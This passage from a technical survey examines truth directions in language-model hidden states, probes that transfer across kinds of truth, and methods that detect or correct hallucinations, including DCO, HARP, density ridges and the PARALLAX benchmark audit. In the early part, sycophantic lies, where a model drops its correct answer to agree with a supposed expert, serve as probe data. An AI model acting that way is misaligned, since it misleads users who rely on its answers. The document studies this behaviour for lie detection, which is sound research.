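The FLEED datasets cover fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional truth. A fictional example is "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and a definitional one is "A triangle has three sides". In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any of the five types transferred well to the other four.

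Two more datasets contain lies. For sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie because it broke the instruction.

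Probes trained on FLEED had AUCs of only about 0.55 on both. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on FLEED. A score below 0.5 is unsurprising because the training labels were the reverse of factual truth.

A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists. But the joint labels don't describe a single property, since a factually true sentence is labeled honest in one dataset and a lie in another. The joint probe must respond to something other than factual accuracy, or to a combination of several features. It is useful for detecting lies, but its direction isn't necessarily the one that separates *T* from the rest of *M*.

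Ordinary training data can hide this difference. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier experiments on models fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in some contexts. When such a model answers truthfully, its upcoming answer is also the correct one, so a probe can learn to track either. In the untruthful contexts, probes from the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those from later layers sometimes tracked the output. New probes trained on correct labels in those contexts recovered the truth nearly as well as probes did in truthful contexts. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even when the truth is still linearly readable.

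The separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods also depends on whether a model has been trained for chat. In the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, probes for four of the FLEED types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

### A better measure of the angle between probes

An ordinary cosine gives every coordinate the same weight, including those in which the states hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

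weighted cosine = *w*ᴬᵀΣ*w*ᴮ / √[(*w*ᴬᵀΣ*w*ᴬ)(*w*ᴮᵀΣ*w*ᴮ)]

Here *w*ᴬ comes from the probe being transferred and *w*ᴮ from one trained on the test dataset. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the states have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is 0.83 because both scores depend mostly on the first axis.

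The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUC between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is partly expected, because probes trained on the test dataset were nearly perfect, and another probe whose scores correlate strongly with theirs will usually rank the statements correctly too. Even so, the result shows that low ordinary cosines between probes are poor evidence of separate truth structures.

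The weighted cosine also avoids the metric problem, because it depends only on the probes' scores, which a change of coordinates leaves intact.

### What remains after erasure

Ying and colleagues used a staged form of iterative nullspace projection to separate general directions from specific ones. They first trained probes on all domains together and removed five directions, one after another. The first direction was at least 85% accurate on every domain. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained new probes on each domain separately. The remaining directions were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

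This is better evidence for local structure than failed transfer, because it identifies directions that work in one domain only. However, the procedure doesn't measure the number of dimensions, because the researchers chose how many directions to extract at each stage, and it can find several accurate directions even when the averages of true and false states differ along only one. Some local directions may also reflect wording, since a language model wrote most of the FLEED statements and may have phrased true and false ones differently.

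The researchers found directions of intermediate generality with LEACE, a method that removes all linearly readable information about one label. When they erased one FLEED truth type and retrained the probes, the probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data. Those probes transferred to some domains but not others, depending on which type was erased. The truth types therefore seem to share overlapping sets of directions.

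Steering along the general direction didn't improve factual answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along different directions and measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of an incorrect answer of the same kind. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones that the model does not itself use. They also note that the test contained only factual questions, while the general direction included variation related to sycophancy.

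### Layer, difficulty and instructions

The truth direction can change even within one subject. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their statements about cities ranged from single facts to claims such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany". Their arithmetic statements had one, two or three operations.

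In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for plain city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements its AUC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. It began to transfer well only in the middle layers.

Bürger and colleagues' formula predicts this reversal when *q*, the direction that flips under negation, outweighs the general direction *g*. At layer 7, *q* explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and *g* about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers *g* dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional truth subspace as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth.

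Difficulty affected transfer more than subject matter did. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple city statements, negated statements and statements joining two facts, but it did much worse on two-step sums. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on counting over five, although a probe trained on counting over five reached 0.82. For three-step sums, even a probe trained on the same task had an AUC of only 0.59 under one prompt, so there was little linearly readable truth to transfer to. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer them correctly.

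Asking the model to judge a statement also changed the direction. Probes trained on bare city facts were almost at right angles to probes trained on the same facts after the question "Is the following correct?" Probes trained with differently worded questions were well aligned with one another. When the model has been asked for a verdict, the final state may encode the answer it is about to give, while the state after a bare statement need not. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple facts without the questions but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with them.

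Findings differ on how much changes in style affect the representation of truth. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that the truth direction for medical questions mostly survives a change of register, such as from formal to informal language, but does not survive negation or a change of source material. It contrasts the register result with *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which found that small surface changes that preserved a statement's meaning made the states for true and false statements harder to separate.

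### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe places every statement on a scale from false to true, even when the model has no information about the statement's subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class of statements containing invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false, even with a calibration step that allowed them to abstain.

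Their own method trains three classifiers, one for each class against the rest. It uses the states at all the tokens in a statement and learns to select the informative ones. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one axis. The effective rank of the two directions averaged 1.93. It is 1 for exact opposites and 2 for equally long vectors at right angles. For a simpler classifier that used only the last token, the effective rank was 1.73.

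Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically. The third class, statements with invented names, may account for part of this result. Suppose that one coordinate encodes truth and another encodes whether the model recognises the names, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). The widest-margin linear classifier that separates true statements from the rest has the direction (2, 1), and the one for false statements has the direction (−2, 1). The cosine between these directions is −0.6 rather than −1, although truth has only one coordinate in this example. Both directions tilt towards familiarity because both classifiers must exclude the invented names.

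In either case, a state can be off *T* without encoding a falsehood. A large distance from *T* may mean that the model does not recognise the subject, so a measure of factual error needs to distinguish this from a shift towards falsehood.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used the same true, false and invented statements to study what happens when the definition of truth changes. They added statements from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and tested 21 models. In one experiment, they relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true and retrained the probe. They measured the retraction rate, the share of real truths that the original probe accepted and the new one rejected.

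The retraction rate was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. The new boundary therefore kept nearly all the real truths on the true side. This fits the idea that fictional and invented statements occupy regions of *M* that a linear boundary can include or exclude without cutting through *T*. The probe's direction may still have changed, because a boundary can tilt considerably through an area with few true states.

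Dies and colleagues also changed the context that the model received. They put 100 fictional or invented statements before each true one and asked whether it was true, false or neither. The median retraction rates were far higher:

| Statements in the context | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of fictional statements | 0.53 | 0.67 |
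| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The two experiments measure different kinds of stability. Relabelling moves only the probe's boundary, while a new context also changes the model's hidden states, so a boundary that is robust to new labels may still be unreliable when the surrounding text changes.

### Consequences for measuring a perpendicular error

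These results best fit a shared core with additions specific to particular kinds of truth, although the core may include features other than truth. A single truth direction that works everywhere is hard to reconcile with the results because probes failed to transfer between factual recall and mathematics, between short and long counting tasks, and between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies. Entirely separate directions are also unlikely, because probes transferred well among the five FLEED types and from one-step arithmetic to city facts.

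Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies test different properties. FLEED and the tasks of Poulis and colleagues mainly test whether a prepared statement is true, while Azizian and colleagues test whether a model's own answer is correct. The state after a model's own answer may also reflect the question's difficulty or the model's confidence, and those signals could differ between reading comprehension and arithmetic.

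If all truths shared one direction, measuring a perpendicular error would be relatively simple. A researcher could estimate the direction from any well-matched set of true and false statements and use it for every question at the same layer. In the two-sheet model, the component of an error along this direction would be the part perpendicular to *T*.

If truth directions are local, the researcher has to identify the relevant domain first. This may be easy, since Azizian and colleagues found that hidden states from different tasks mostly form separate clusters, and that correct and incorrect answers differ much less than tasks do. Using a direction from another domain would split the error misleadingly. For example, if two domains' truth directions have a cosine of 0.3, an error entirely along one of them has only 9% of its squared length along the other. The remaining 91% would appear parallel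 to *T*, although the error has no parallel part.

A shared core can produce the same low cosine. Let the truth direction in domain *i* be

*gᵢ* = *s* + *uᵢ*

where *s* is the shared core and *uᵢ* is the local addition. Suppose that the local additions all have the same length |*u*| and are at right angles to *s* and to each other. The cosine between any two domains is then

cosine = |*s*|² / (|*s*|² + |*u*|²)

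which is also the share of each direction's squared length that comes from the core. A cosine of 0.3 would mean that the core accounts for 30%. This calculation applies to the directions between true and false states, so cosines between probe weights give only a rough guide. Small values are also hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues estimate that their states have fewer than 100 effective dimensions, and in 100 dimensions the chance standard deviation is 0.1, so a cosine of 0.15 could easily be chance.

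With a 30% core, projecting an error onto *s* would recover 30% of its perpendicular squared length, compared with 9% for a direction taken from another domain. That may be enough to detect the error if little else makes the states vary along *s*. Measuring the full perpendicular component would still require *uᵢ*, and so labelled examples from the same domain and layer, with the same kind of prompt.

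## Errors that leave the manifold

Errors at right angles to a surface would be relatively easy to detect and remove. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise* that hallucinations have this form. They locate the error in attention heads, which operate in parallel within a layer and each add a vector to the residual stream. They hypothesize that most heads add information that fits the context, while a few add a component perpendicular to it, and that this component steers the model away from the facts.

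### How the correction works

Their method, Dynamic Contextual Orthogonalization (DCO), needs no training. It acts on the middle and late layers while the model writes. At each layer, DCO normalises the incoming hidden state and scales it to length one. The result is the context anchor *c*, which Zhao and colleagues take to sum up what the model has gathered from the context so far. DCO then splits the output *o* of each head into two parts:

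*o*∥ = (*o* · *c*) *c*

*o*⊥ = *o* − *o*∥

The perpendicular ratio is

ρ = |*o*⊥| / |*o*|

A ratio of 0 means that the output runs along the anchor, and a ratio of 1 means that it is at right angles to it. DCO compares each head with the others in its layer. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ over the layer's heads, a head's z-score is

*z* = (ρ − μ) / σ

A gate converts the z-score into a factor between 0 and 1:

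λ = 1 / (1 + exp[β(*z* − τ)])

The threshold τ sets how unusual a head must be before the gate closes, and β sets how abruptly it closes. The layer then sums *o*∥ + λ*o*⊥ over its heads instead of the original outputs.

For example, suppose a layer has four heads in a two-dimensional space, with the anchor at (1, 0). Three heads output (4, 3), (4, −3) and (4, 3), so each has a ρ of 0.6. The fourth outputs (0, 5) and has a ρ of 1. The mean ρ is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.173, which gives z-scores of −0.58 for the first three heads and 1.73 for the fourth. With τ = 1 and β = 4, values chosen for this example, λ is 0.998 for the first three and 0.05 for the fourth. Ordinary attention would add (12, 8) to the hidden state, but the corrected layer adds (12, 3.25).

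### One direction in place of a manifold

The anchor is a single direction, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as standing for a "context manifold". It is neither *M* nor the accurate set *T*, and it is built without truth labels or saved states. A head's output could lie along any tangent direction of *M* other than *c* and still count as perpendicular.

A random vector in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B has a ρ of about 0.9999, so ρ can be close to 1 by chance alone. A head whose output has a cosine of 0.3 with the anchor still has a ρ of 0.95.

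The z-score removes this baseline by comparing heads with one another, but it works poorly when most heads in a layer have a ρ near 1. Since ρ can't exceed 1, the outliers in such a layer are at the low end. Suppose 28 of 32 heads have a ρ of 1 and four have a ρ of 0.9. The 28 heads have a z-score of only 0.38. With β = 4 and τ = 1, the gate leaves 92% of their perpendicular components in place. With τ = 0, it leaves 18%, suppressing nearly the whole layer rather than a few unusual heads. Zhao and colleagues draw the opposite distribution, with most heads at low ρ and a tail of hallucinating heads near 1, but their figure is only a schematic. They adjust τ and β for each task and don't give the values.

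Attention also adds new information through the perpendicular component. A head that writes exactly along the hidden state changes only the state's length, and the next layer rescales the state to a standard size before using it. If the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and a head retrieves "Canberra", the head has to add that information largely at right angles to the existing state. The fourth head in the example could be doing this. Normalised states lie on a sphere with *c* as the normal direction, so the supposed noise orthogonal to *c* is parallel to the sphere's surface.

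The ratio also does not depend on sign. A head that outputs −*c* has a ρ of 0, so it counts as fully aligned with the context even though it cancels part of the state.

Zhao and colleagues don't compare ρ for right and wrong answers, which would test the hypothesis directly. They infer the link from improved benchmark scores and from one example, a prompt in which the invented company Banana Inc. launches a phone. The unmodified model continues with Apple and the iPhone, while the model with DCO keeps to Banana Inc. They describe the heads responsible for "Apple" as outliers but give no ρ for them. A useful control would replace the anchor with a random direction and apply the same gate. If the scores improved just as much, the improvement would not depend on the context.

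O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, give a reason to doubt that such errors are noise. They used a linear probe on a second model, which is given the text, to detect statements the context doesn't support. The probe needed only one direction, whereas noise would point in different directions from one text to the next. The probe's direction might still be perpendicular to each context's anchor.

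### Benchmark gains and losses

Zhao and colleagues tested DCO on the instruction-tuned Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the table, "greedy" means ordinary generation where the model always picks the most probable token. All scores are percentages. The competing methods change the output probabilities instead of the hidden states. Context-aware decoding (CAD) favours tokens that the context makes more likely, contrastive decoding (CD) compares the model with a weaker one, and DeCoRe compares the model with a version of itself with some retrieval heads masked.

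| Benchmark | 8B, greedy | 8B, DCO | 70B, greedy | 70B, DCO | Best other method, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, whole prompts | 70.24 | 74.68 | 77.45 | 85.77 | 78.56 (DeCoRe) |
| NQ-Open, with a passage | 69.68 | 74.95 | 71.07 | 79.51 | 72.51 (DeCoRe) |
| NQ-Open, without a passage | 29.04 | 30.92 | 40.08 | 43.62 | 40.41 (DeCoRe) |
| XSum summaries, factual consistency | 47.61 | 56.70 | 61.32 | 60.87 | 65.61 (CAD) |
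| NQ-Swap | 60.62 | 62.96 | 76.11 | 75.33 | 84.70 (CAD) |
| TruthfulQA, single best answer | 39.41 | 40.39 | 49.57 | 48.23 | 57.77 (CD) |
| MuSiQue, with passages and written reasoning | 69.84 | 69.01 | 74.43 | 74.27 | 75.05 (DeCoRe) |

The largest gains at 70B are on IFEval (8.3 points) and NQ-Open with a passage (8.4 points). IFEval checks whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, so its gain is weak evidence about factual errors. The NQ-Open gain is more relevant because the model has to find the answer in a passage.

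The rest of the table doesn't fit the proposed mechanism well. In NQ-Swap, the passage contains a false answer in place of the real one, and giving that false answer counts as correct. DCO should help most here if it works by favouring context over memory, but with DCO the 70B model scored slightly lower than with greedy decoding and more than nine points lower than with CAD. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, DCO scored below greedy decoding in all four comparisons that supplied passages. Yet it improved scores on NQ-Open without a passage, where the anchor has little context to summarise.

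NQ-Swap also shows why agreement with the context differs from truth. A model that repeats the passage's false answer is faithful to the passage, but if the question is about the real world, the model's state is off *T*. A method that perfectly pulled states towards agreement with the context would therefore make such answers less accurate.

### Distance from a density ridge

Other researchers use departure from a surface to detect errors rather than correct them. Shamsi (2026), in *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection*, measures distance from a curve that describes how correct answers unfold. While a model writes, its final-layer state moves from one token to the next. Shamsi summarises this path with six numbers: its mean and greatest curvature, its mean and greatest step length, its straightness, and the point at which the curvature peaks. If Δₜ is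 the step from token *t* to the next, the curvature is

κₜ = |Δₜ₊₁ − Δₜ| / [(|Δₜ| + |Δₜ₊₁|)/2]²

Two steps of length one give a curvature of 0 if they point the same way and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

Each answer becomes a point in a six-dimensional space. Shamsi estimates how densely the correct answers fill this space and finds the ridge of the density, a curve from which the density falls off in all five perpendicular directions. For a new question, the model writes five answers, and the detector averages the distances from their points to the ridge. Position along the ridge doesn't affect the score, so the detector measures perpendicular departures. But the ridge is a curve through summary statistics of paths, so a path could be far from it even if every hidden state on the path was on *M*.

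The ridge uses only correct answers, but an earlier projection step needs labels for both correct and incorrect ones. With 200 labelled questions, the method had AUCs of 0.934 to 1.000 in seven combinations of model and dataset, five of them with models that take images as well as text. The log probability of the answer had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.91 in the five combinations for which Shamsi lists it.

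These figures come from 60 test questions per combination. If half the answers were wrong, an AUC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.03. In one combination, the ridge reached 0.934 and a simpler nearest-neighbour score reached 0.907, so the ridge's advantage there could be chance. The seven results come from six different versions of the method. If Shamsi chose each version by its test score, the AUCs are too high.

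### Drift across layers

Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics (Mir, 2025) tracks how a model's representation of a text changes from layer to layer rather than from token to token. At each layer, the method averages the hidden states of all tokens, and a small trained network maps the average into a 256-dimensional space. Another network maps a sentence embedding of the text into the same space. The method measures alignment as the cosine between the two resulting vectors. Mir reports that true texts move steadily towards their embeddings while false ones drift away, and gives an AUC of 0.96 on TruthfulQA and synthetic pairs of true and false statements.

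Mir calls the embedding "ground truth", but it encodes the text under test, not the correct answer. The reference for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is the embedding of that same sentence. The labels are what separate the two groups. During training, the penalty is

(1 − *s*)² for a true text

max(0, *s* + 0.3)² for a false text

The networks therefore learn to bring true texts close to their own embeddings and to push false ones to a cosine of −0.3 or below. At an alignment of 0.2, a true text has a penalty of 0.64 and a false one 0.25, so training raises the true text's alignment and lowers the false one's. The drift may partly result from this training, and it doesn't establish that the model's own states leave a surface. The method is best described as a supervised classifier that uses every layer.

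Methods that use drift disagree on whether hallucinated answers drift more or less than correct ones. *D2HScore* (2025), which needs no training, treats larger shifts between layers as a sign of coherent reasoning, so hallucinated answers should drift less. A distinction by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) may explain the disagreement. They separate confused hallucinations, in which the model's internal processing is unstable, from stubborn ones, in which the states converge too early. Confused hallucinations could then drift more than correct answers and stubborn ones less, so a detector that flagged only large drift would miss the stubborn ones.

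### Drops between reasoning steps

A long answer can go wrong at one step even when most of it is sound. *Mind the Gap* describes reasoning as a path on a latent "Evidence Manifold" and a hallucination as an Evidence Drop, a sudden fall in the support for a step. The paper's detector scores an answer by its worst drop.

Suppose a model's confidence over five steps is 0.95, 0.93, 0.50, 0.92 and 0.94. The average is 0.85, so a detector that averages confidence over the whole answer would trust it more than an answer with a steady confidence of 0.80. But the drop of 0.43 between the second and third steps suggests a possible error at the third step.

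The detector needs no labels or training. *Mind the Gap* reports improvements over whole-answer uncertainty scores on GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, three collections of mathematical problems or solutions. It reports them as selective accuracy (accuracy on the answers the detector accepts) and as the trade-off between errors and the share of answers accepted, not as an AUC. The method measures confidence rather than distance from a set of hidden states, so the surface is mainly a way of describing it. A model might reason from a false premise without any drop in confidence.

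*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) uses hidden states to find the first wrong step in a model's reasoning. It scores the change in hidden state from one step to the next by its size, its acceleration and how well it keeps its direction. Like the density ridge, this approach measures whether a path is unusual, which is only indirect evidence that a statement is false.

### Directions that the output layer ignores

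Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, search for errors in a part of the hidden state that has almost no effect on the next token. The output layer multiplies the final state by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token. Singular value decomposition sorts the directions of the space by how strongly *W* amplifies them:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + ... + σ_d*u*_d*v*_dᵀ

Here the *v* vectors are directions in the space of hidden states, the *u* vectors are patterns of token scores, and the strengths σ decrease from left to right. A component of length *a* along *v*ᵢ changes the token scores by *a*σᵢ*u*ᵢ, so it has little effect when σᵢ is small. Hu and colleagues keep the weakest directions, which they describe as about 5% of the total. Their best results used 256 directions in models with a total of 3,584 or 4,096 directions.

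HARP calls these directions the reasoning subspace because it expects them to hold the model's intermediate work. The decomposition shows only that the output layer nearly ignores them. The subspace is at right angles to the directions that determine the next token, but it isn't defined by truth or by typical states, so a large component in it doesn't mean that a state has left *M* or *T*. HARP scores each token by giving the 256 coordinates to a small neural network trained on labelled answers, not by measuring distance, and takes the highest token score as the score for the whole answer.

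HARP had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on four question-answering datasets in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The best competing method on each dataset had between 0.63 and 0.85, but HARP has an advantage because the competing methods don't train on correctness labels. A fairer comparison uses the same classifier with different directions. On NQ Open with Qwen, the AUC was 0.84 with the weakest directions, 0.68 with random ones and 0.63 without projection. On TruthfulQA, the AUCs were 0.88, 0.69 and 0.71. The choice of subspace therefore matters, and it is surprising that a signal about errors is easiest to detect in directions that have little effect on the output layer.

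The labels limit how far one can trust these figures. An answer counted as correct if its wording, or its meaning as scored automatically, was close enough to a reference answer, so a correct answer in unusual words could count as a hallucination. Every question for which none of the model's sampled answers matched the reference also went into the test set, so some of the AUC may come from recognising questions the model can't answer rather than from detecting a particular wrong answer.

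### An audit of the test material

Benchmark design affects many reported AUCs. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six common test corpora. Four of the corpora (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a collection of legal questions) put prepared answers in the prompt, pairing a correct answer with a hallucinated one, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the model writes its own answer, which human experts or an automatic judge then label.

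Their main control uses only the words of the answers. The table compares it with four detectors in Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is a trained probe on one hidden state, and DRIFT, introduced by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, is a trained probe on the differences between states at four layers. The other two detectors need no truth labels. HaloScope, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu implement it, measures how poorly a flat subspace fitted to saved states reconstructs a new state. HalluShift measures the angle between the states at two layers.

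| Corpus | Words only | SAPLMA | DRIFT | HaloScope | HalluShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The words-only control is hard to interpret. As printed, its formula compares the hallucinated answer with the correct one, so it gives one score per pair and can't rank the two answers. If the code instead compares each answer with the correct one, it relies on knowing the correct answer, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. A rerun of HaluEval is better evidence. DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

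Supervised probes still worked on HaluBench, where SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 over twelve models. Wording may also explain some of this performance, since the words-only control scored 0.77 there. On RAGTruth, whose answers summarise or use supplied passages, Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table shows one method at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The higher-scoring method measures how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers. The two best probes from HaluBench were at chance on RAGTruth.

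The audit also tests whether movement between layers adds any information beyond the states themselves. *Truth as a Trajectory* argues that it does, because probes on a single layer tend to learn surface word patterns. But when Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave their probe the states from several layers without subtracting them, the average AUC was 0.72 on TruthfulQA and 0.88 on HaluBench, compared with 0.67 and 0.88 for DRIFT. This is unsurprising, because a linear probe that has the states from two layers can compute their difference itself.

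Among the detectors above, the audit's criticism applies most strongly to Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics, because its AUC of 0.96 comes from TruthfulQA and synthetic pairs with prepared text. Cho and colleagues' AUCs of about 0.98 on HaluEval are also doubtful as evidence about truth, although their probes read one answer at a time. HARP used TruthfulQA, but its prompts contained only the question and the model wrote the answer. Shamsi also sampled the model's own answers, and only one of the seven combinations used HaluEval. *Mind the Gap* used none of the six corpora. DCO is a correction rather than a detector, and TruthfulQA is only one of its benchmarks.

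HaloScope, which relies on reconstruction error, gives the most direct test here of whether errors leave *M*. It performed at chance on five corpora and reached 0.67 on HaluBench, in line with the weak label-free scores that Cho and colleagues found for misconceptions. When Hu and colleagues ran their own tests of HaloScope, its AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 and was highest on TriviaQA, so some short factual errors may be detectable without labels. HalluShift scored 0.31 on HaluBench, well below 0.5, which suggests that hallucinated answers moved less between layers than correct ones. That agrees with *D2HScore* and is the reverse of the pattern that a detector of drifting states relies on.

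## Errors that stay on the manifold

Most of HaloScope's scores were near chance, as we would expect if hidden states usually stay on the activation manifold *M* when the model makes a factual error. A detector that measures only distance from *M* gives every state on *M* the same score, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### What distance can't detect

Let *r*(*h*) be the distance from a state *h* to the nearest point on some surface. A distance-based detector computes a score *f*(*r*(*h*)), where *f* can be any function. If an error moves the state from one point on the surface to another, *r* is zero at both points, so the score is *f*(0) for both and no choice of *f* can distinguish the two states.

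Real states usually lie slightly off any fitted surface. If right and wrong states have the same distribution of distances from it, a detector based on distance has an AUC of 0.5, however far the errors move along the surface. A higher AUC means that wrong states also tend to be nearer to the surface or further from it. Projecting a wrong state to the nearest point on the surface likewise doesn't correct its movement along the surface.

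A detector can instead estimate density, or how common states are in each part of a surface, and flag states in sparse regions. But it may miss a popular misconception in a dense region and flag an obscure fact in a sparse one, so density is a poor indicator of truth.

Detecting movement along the surface takes some further information:

- The input. A state for "The capital of New Zealand is Wellington" is wrong only because the question was about Australia.
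- Labels. Examples marked true or false can show a probe which parts of *M* belong to the accurate set *T*.
- Outside evidence. A reference document can contradict an answer that looks ordinary in every other way.

### Reachable states in a world model

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest experimental statement of this limit. It studies world models rather than language models. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. The one in *MEND* encodes an image as 196 tokens, one per patch, with 384 numbers in each token. Given the current encoding *z* and an action *a*, it predicts the next encoding *ẑ*.

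Let *R*(*z*) be the set of states that can follow *z* under any action, and *R*(*z*, *a*) the set that can follow it under the action taken. A prediction outside *R*(*z*, *a*) is a hallucination, and Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish two types:

- An unreachable state is outside *R*(*z*), so no action could produce it. An example is a wall that dissolves.
- An incorrect action outcome is inside *R*(*z*) but outside *R*(*z*, *a*). For example, the agent might move left after an action that should move it right.

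Like *M*, *R*(*z*) contains everything plausible, and an incorrect action outcome is at distance zero from it. The two test environments, WALL and POINTMAZE, are deterministic, so *R*(*z*, *a*) is essentially a single point and resembles the target state *h\**.

MEND detects and corrects errors with one network, trained only on real transitions. Training adds random noise of scale σ to a real next state, and the network learns to output the noise vector divided by −σ². Its output *s* then approximates the direction in which valid states become more common. When σ is small and *ẑ* is at distance *r* from *R*(*z*), *s* points towards the nearest reachable state, and

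|*s*| ≈ *r*/σ²

corrected state = *ẑ* + σ²*s*

For example, with σ = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1, the output has length 40. Multiplying by σ² gives a step of 0.1, just enough to reach the surface. If the error only moves the prediction along *R*(*z*), *r* is zero, so there is almost nothing to detect or correct.

| | WALL | POINTMAZE |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUC | 0.801 | 0.691 |
| Detection AUC, single Gaussian fitted to valid states | 0.648 | 0.631 |
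| Reduction in one-step error | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Predictions improved | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The detection scores measure something slightly different from reachability. Alrasheed and colleagues labelled a prediction incorrect if its error was above the median, so half the predictions were incorrect by definition. They also used σ = 0.39 for detection, which is much larger than the value they used for correction, so the score may partly reflect density along the surface.

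Correction improved nearly every prediction, but only slightly. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the small gains to the tangent part of the error, which they say no correction can remove. They did not measure this part separately. If correction had removed the whole normal part, a 6.4% reduction in an error's length would mean that the tangent part made up 0.936², or about 88%, of its squared length. For a 3.0% reduction, the share would be 94%. These shares are possible if the model mostly puts the agent in the wrong place. But the correction may also have failed to remove much of the normal part, since the network only approximates the right direction and values of σ above 0.08 made predictions worse.

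Another result from Alrasheed and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a large tangent part. They built a second detector that infers the action from *z* and *ẑ* and compares it with the action taken. It should respond to incorrect action outcomes, but its AUC in WALL was 0.490. They explain that the world model receives the action as input, so even its wrong predictions usually fit that action. If so, the model's errors don't move far along *R*(*z*). Giving the action to the main network didn't help either (AUC 0.799).

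A researcher could settle the question with a simulator by running many actions from the same state, encoding the outcomes and finding the one nearest to each wrong prediction. The distance from the prediction to that outcome would measure the normal part of the error, and the distance from that outcome to the true one would measure the movement along *R*(*z*).

### Wrong answers that fit the question

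Marín's taxonomy of hallucinations makes a similar division for language, using sentence embeddings rather than hidden states. Type I answers ignore a document supplied with the question. Type II answers invent content foreign to the topic, such as claiming that FDIC, the US deposit insurer, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". Type III answers get a detail wrong but stay inside the plausibility region, such as saying that the FDIC insures deposits up to $500,000, when the standard limit is $250,000.

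Marín tried to detect type III errors in 800 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA. The angle between the embeddings of question and answer averaged 0.782 radians for true answers and 0.763 for false ones, and it separated the two with an AUC of 0.478. He concludes that embeddings can't reveal this type of error.

His other results suggest a narrower conclusion. A second index uses the direction from question to answer. If *u* is that direction for a new answer and *m* is the average direction for verified correct answers, both scaled to length one, the index is

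Γ = *u* · *m*

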